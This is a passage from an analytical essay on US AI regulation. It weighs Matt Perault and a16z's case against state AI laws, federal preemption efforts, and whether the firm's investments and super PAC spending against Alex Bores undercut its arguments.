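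In its Pike argument, xAI said that it would have to change Grok nationwide, and that federal and state law already prohibited the discrimination in question. It said that any retraining would take "significant economic and engineering investment", but gave no figure in that argument. It also quoted White House statements about winning the AI race. The April essay complains about this kind of record.

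The court did not rule on these claims. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, but its announcement relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and did not mention the Commerce Clause. Days later the court suspended the deadlines at the request of all three parties, because Colorado's legislators might change the act before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislators did so, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal and replacement to 14 May.

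The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower than the old act. A business must tell people when it uses automated technology that materially influences an important decision about them, and after an unfavourable decision it must explain the technology's role. This is closer to use-based regulation than the old act was, but it still imposes duties before anyone has proved harm. It also applies to organisations of every size, which an advocate for Little Tech would be unlikely to want.

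Colorado was still working on the detailed rules in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses. If someone challenges the new law under Pike, the court may have as little evidence to weigh as it had before.

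### Whether Congress should override the states

Wiener and Bores defend state action mainly by citing federal inaction. Wiener told TechCrunch in September 2025 that he had little faith in the federal government to pass meaningful AI safety rules and thought the technology industry had captured the Trump administration. Bores holds that states should act until Congress does. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that congressional inaction gives states no extra power. That is correct as constitutional law, but it answers Wiener and Bores only if their laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. If the laws are valid, states already have the power they need, and Congress's failure to act is a good reason to use it. By Perault and Ramaswamy's own count, states enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024 and Congress enacted none, which supports the complaint about Congress.

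Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a patchwork of state laws favours large platforms, and they report that legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March 2026. That count overstates the problem, since most bills never become law, and many of those that do concern uses of AI that Perault would leave to the states anyway. The two main state laws for frontier developers now largely agree, but they could diverge again if New York's new office uses its rule-making power. A single federal standard would remove that risk, and a developer could prefer one for this reason without accepting the rest of Perault's case.

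He would leave harmful conduct within a state's borders to that state rather than have Congress regulate the whole field. For example, he and Ramaswamy see no constitutional problem with a New York proposal to impose liability when chatbots impersonate licensed professionals.

Writing that division into a statute is difficult. One common approach is to exempt "generally applicable" laws from preemption, but the Institute for Law & AI has pointed out that this leaves the reach of preemption unclear. The New York chatbot proposal, which Perault supports, is aimed at AI, so it may not count as generally applicable and could be preempted. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it would probably survive, and a court could still use it to decide how carefully a developer should have tested a model. A statute that preempted rules on development but spared rules on use would fit Perault's position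 better, but judges would then have to distinguish the two, including in hard cases such as unreleased models and accidents during testing.

Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. In their essay two months later, Perault and Ramaswamy distanced themselves from both those who wanted states to stay out of AI entirely and those who thought states should fill every gap.

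President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told agencies to explore withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that only Congress can displace valid state law, and that the president alone cannot attach new conditions to grants. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Ramaswamy and Perault's April essay treats the order mainly as a possible source of evidence, because officials who challenge state laws will have to assess the costs of those laws.

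Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise bill that appeared in June 2026, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains that the bill would preempt state laws on AI development, which is roughly where Perault draws the line. But the bill would also impose federal duties on developers. One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

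Perault's two positions could lead to different responses to this kind of bargain. Someone who mainly wants one national rulebook could accept federal duties in exchange for it, while someone who mainly wants to leave development alone might prefer a few modest state laws to a strict federal one. Perault opposes a federal version of SB 53's safety framework, even though a federal law could end the patchwork he complains about. This suggests that leaving development alone matters more to him, though he was not talking about this draft in particular. The firm's roadmap accepts a federal duty to publish basic facts about a model, so he would presumably accept that duty in exchange for preemption.

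The November 2026 elections have made an exchange on such easy terms less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation than the president does, and that he can veto it. Londono sees an opening for a light federal law that both sides could accept. If they cannot agree on one, California's and New York's laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

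## Whether a16z's investments and political spending discredit his case

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections that produced the new Congress, and a16z was among the donors. Many critics treat the firm's money as enough reason to distrust what it says about AI law. A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could distort a judgment that other people rely on. Perault is an open advocate, so nobody expects him to be neutral, but lawmakers rely on him for information about startups, and he presents his proposals as good for the public as well as for his employer.

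Critics make three separate charges. The first is that a16z would profit from the policies Perault recommends, which is a reason to check his claims carefully. The second is that the firm's conduct contradicts its stated aims, for instance by funding harmful products while calling for harmful uses to be punished. If true, that would cast doubt on the firm's sincerity. The third is that a16z gets its way by spending money instead of persuading people. That would be a fault in how laws get made, and it could explain why a bad argument wins.

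a16z's investments and political spending would not prove Perault's argument wrong. His argument requires that safety protocols prevent few accidents, and whether they do does not depend on who employs him.

a16z's interest matters more when Perault asks people to take the firm's word for something. While criticising the $100 million threshold in New York's RAISE bill, he told Labenz on Cognitive Revolution that a technical colleague had said every model costs that much to build. Perault said he trusted the colleague because he lacked the expertise to judge the claim. Few legislators could judge it either, and it is hard to reconcile with the $25 million models that Perault mentioned moments later.

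In 2024 Scott Wiener accused a16z of misdescribing SB 1047 during its campaign against the bill. Perault had not yet joined the firm, so it is fairer to judge him on his own record. That record includes the mistaken claim, made with Ramaswamy, that RAISE would bind every developer of open-source models.

### The companies a16z has backed

*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, January 2026) is the most detailed attack on the firm's conduct. It surveys 18 a16z investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI industry. Johnston chose the investments he considered most notorious and acknowledged that he had not reviewed the full portfolio. They include AI companion apps that he links to suicide and to disturbing behaviour toward children, a company that promotes cheating with AI on tests and in job interviews, gambling platforms, and financial companies "implicated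 in fraud and illegality". Another company hosts thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which target identifiable women. a16z did not respond to his request for comment, and Perault does not appear to have replied to Johnston's survey either.

Johnston sees "a pattern of behavior" involving hundreds of millions of dollars. A list of the worst cases can show what the firm is willing to fund only if the allegations are true and the firm either knew of the problem when it invested or kept its stake after learning of it. Even then, the list can't show how common such investments are. Saying that a company is "linked to" a suicide or "implicated in" fraud also doesn't mean that a court or regulator has found it liable.

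In October 2025 a16z's Speedrun programme invested $1 million in Doublespeed, a startup that runs thousands of fake social media accounts on racks of real phones. The accounts scroll, search and comment as a person would, so that the platforms' software treats their AI-generated advertisements as human posts. Johnston's evidence comes from the company's own marketing, its founder's public statements, reporting by the news site 404 Media and data that a hacker obtained in December 2025. This is good evidence of what Doublespeed does, but it isn't a legal finding, and the violation that 404 Media reported was of the platforms' policies. Johnston himself says that such tactics can do damage even where they don't explicitly break the law.

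Doublespeed both supports and weakens Perault's argument. It is a harmful use of AI that laws on frontier developers, such as SB 53, would not address. If an invented patient makes false claims for a health product, the existing law on deceptive trade practices seems to apply, as Perault would predict. Yet Doublespeed's founder, Zuhair Lakhani, said of his earlier work advertising supplements to old people that it should be "kind of illegal" and that he didn't know how it was allowed. So either the law has a gap or nobody was enforcing it. Johnston warns that if a16z gets its way, lawmakers might never update the rules. That is unfair to Perault's written position, which accepts new laws to fill gaps, but he does not appear to have said whether he would want one for a company like Doublespeed.

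The firm's own programme would regulate some of its investments. The suicide protocol in its roadmap for Congress would apply to companion apps that know a user is a minor, which counts against the suspicion that a16z designed the programme purely to protect its portfolio. The deepfake platform is a harder case because it hosts models that some people build and others use to make the images. A law on harmful use would have to settle when the host is responsible, and an investor in the host gains if the host is rarely held responsible. Moving regulation from development to use therefore doesn't remove the firm's conflict of interest.

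### Whose interests "Little Tech" covers

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that the firm's political efforts were "entirely focused on defending Little Tech". Six days later, in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) pointed out that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees since announcing its entry into politics the previous December. Most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main election committee, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their primaries. Many crypto companies are small, so this spending doesn't refute the "Little Tech" label, but it does suggest that the firm defends the kinds of startup it owns shares in rather than small companies in general.

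In June 2026, Mike Masnick wrote in the Techdirt article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that a16z's "Little Tech" label had always seemed insincere because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, which Masnick called "the most anti-little tech company around". He also accused both a16z founders of abandoning their principles. They had backed Trump in 2024 partly because they expected him to leave AI developers alone. By June 2026, his administration had made Anthropic switch off two models and made OpenAI limit the release of one of its own, yet Masnick could find no sign that either founder regretted the choice. He concluded that they had wanted access to power all along.

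Silence is weak evidence of motive, and Masnick was not writing about Perault, who opposes licensing models on principle. The seat on Meta's board is stronger evidence, because a director has a duty to Meta, and Little Tech is supposed to be competing with Meta.

a16z also owns part of the frontier. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, and xAI listed it among the backers of its May 2024 funding round. Neither company is little. Perault and Ramaswamy's constitutional arguments, which xAI's suit against Colorado resembled, were therefore useful to a company in which their firm had invested, whatever their reasons for making them.

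It is less obvious which way these stakes should push him. If Perault is right that development-stage rules entrench the leading developers, such rules would make a16z's share of OpenAI more valuable, and by opposing them he is arguing against part of his employer's interest. If he is wrong, and the rules cost the leaders money while sparing startups, a16z's holdings in those leading companies gain when he helps defeat such rules. The stakes therefore look most damaging to his case if his argument about competition has already failed.

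### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

The charge that money replaces argument is mostly about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including a16z, to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. Another major donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

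Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of RAISE in the State Assembly, who ran in 2026 for Jerry Nadler's congressional seat in New York's 12th district. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records for the Intercept and found that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on that year's primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing Bores.

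Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* reported. Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. These totals don't show whether the attacks caused his defeat, because the $21.3 million includes money spent on his behalf and voters had several other candidates to choose from.

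The advertisements are better evidence for the charge than the result is. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Neither line is about AI, and a donor who wanted to persuade the public about AI law is unlikely to have paid for both. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and the super PAC did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

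The spending has not reliably produced victories, however. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, while its network reported $34 million in cash. The AI super PACs had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction.

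None of these critics accuses Perault of running the campaigns, but the money still affects how lawmakers hear him. Those who meet him know that his employer helped fund a campaign against a politician who wrote a bill he opposed, and he doesn't have to mention it for them to see the risk of opposing him. The firm also has influence beyond campaign spending. Johnston credits it with successfully pushing for Trump's executive order against state AI laws and notes that former partners took important government posts. In a 2026 conversation with Perault that a16z published, McCune praised the White House's AI team and mentioned that it included a former colleague.

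The firm does not avoid discussing its political work. In March 2026, Perault and Ramaswamy appeared on a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS listed a16z's entrance into politics as one of the topics in *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026).

McCune has made a counter-charge against effective altruists, members of a movement whose donors fund much AI safety work. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a conversation from autumn 2025, he said they had spent ten years paying for think tanks and nonprofits that spread fear of AI. He said their spending "dwarfed" the industry's and that he and Perault were "playing catch up", but he gave no figures. Perault, who was also in the conversation, neither repeated the claim nor disputed it. He turned instead to how large companies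 had negotiated AI commitments with the White House without startups taking part.

There is money on the other side too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which supports tighter rules than Leading the Future does. Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. By Perault's reasoning, Anthropic has a commercial motive, since rules that burden smaller rivals would help it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers, executives and investors, including Altman, Andreessen and Horowitz, at more than $180 million for the 2026 elections. Anyone who dismisses Perault because of who pays him would also have to dismiss Anthropic's support for regulation.

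### How Perault answers the charge of self-interest

Perault's main reply is that a16z's interest is long-term. He told Labenz that the firm's funds last about ten years, whereas Facebook employees received their shares over four. He argued that if people rushed to buy AI products and the market collapsed a year later because of widespread harm, the firm would not get the returns it wants. He also told McCune that it is bad for a16z when people have "scammy, problematic experiences" with AI or come to think that it corrodes their communities.

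This incentive is real, and it should be stronger for a firm with stakes across the industry than for a single startup, because one company's scandal can damage the others. But a venture fund makes most of its money from a few very successful companies and expects many of the rest to fail. A startup that harms its users can still be a good investment if it grows before the law catches up, and the users bear much of the damage. a16z's investment in Doublespeed is awkward for Perault because a business built on fake people is close to what he said the firm had reason to avoid.

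The ten-year argument is also weak when applied to the dangers that frontier safety laws address. Labenz pointed out that most people now expect AI to match human abilities in general in less than ten years. He immediately went on to ask about a California bill, and Perault answered that question instead. In a catastrophe, an investor can lose only the money it invested, so a long horizon does not make the firm bear the full harm.

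Perault's second reply is that a16z does not speak for big technology companies. He told Labenz that their interests sometimes overlap with the firm's and sometimes don't, and he called the overlap "beside the point". One difference concerns the California bill SB 813, which would have given AI developers some protection from lawsuits if they opted into standards that a private body would administer with the state's approval. Perault saw promise in the idea but worried that every large company would pay for the protection while startups carried the legal risk. But the overlap is considerable on the laws this dispute is mainly about. OpenAI's president and a16z financed the same super PAC, whose chief target had written one of those laws.

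He also denies that "regulate harmful use" is meant to distract lawmakers into doing nothing. He raised this suspicion himself, telling Labenz that people hear "don't regulate development" and then "the ears close up". He complained to McCune that "99.9%" of the people they talk to think the firm wants no regulation at all. He answers that prosecutors, regulators and legislators would have plenty to do, from building discrimination cases to closing gaps in criminal law. In the 2026 conversation, he gave the example of bills that would keep minors from using AI and also make it a crime to solicit a child for sex. He opposes the ban but would support closing any loophole in the law on solicitation.

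Positions like that are too specific to be just a diversion, but it is doubtful that the firm cares about them as much as it cares about blocking rules on development. The roadmap's call for Congress to fund enforcement costs a16z nothing. The suspicion would be much harder to sustain if the firm spent as freely to elect candidates who promised more money for prosecutors as it did to defeat candidates like Bores.

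Perault has been candid about what a16z stands to lose. He told Labenz that if only a couple of companies can build at the frontier, "we can't invest in startups to grow". That concedes the first charge, since a16z would profit if he succeeded. He then added that monopolies tend to innovate slowly. Slower innovation would affect everyone, not just a16z and its investors, so his critics have to answer that point whatever they think of his employer.
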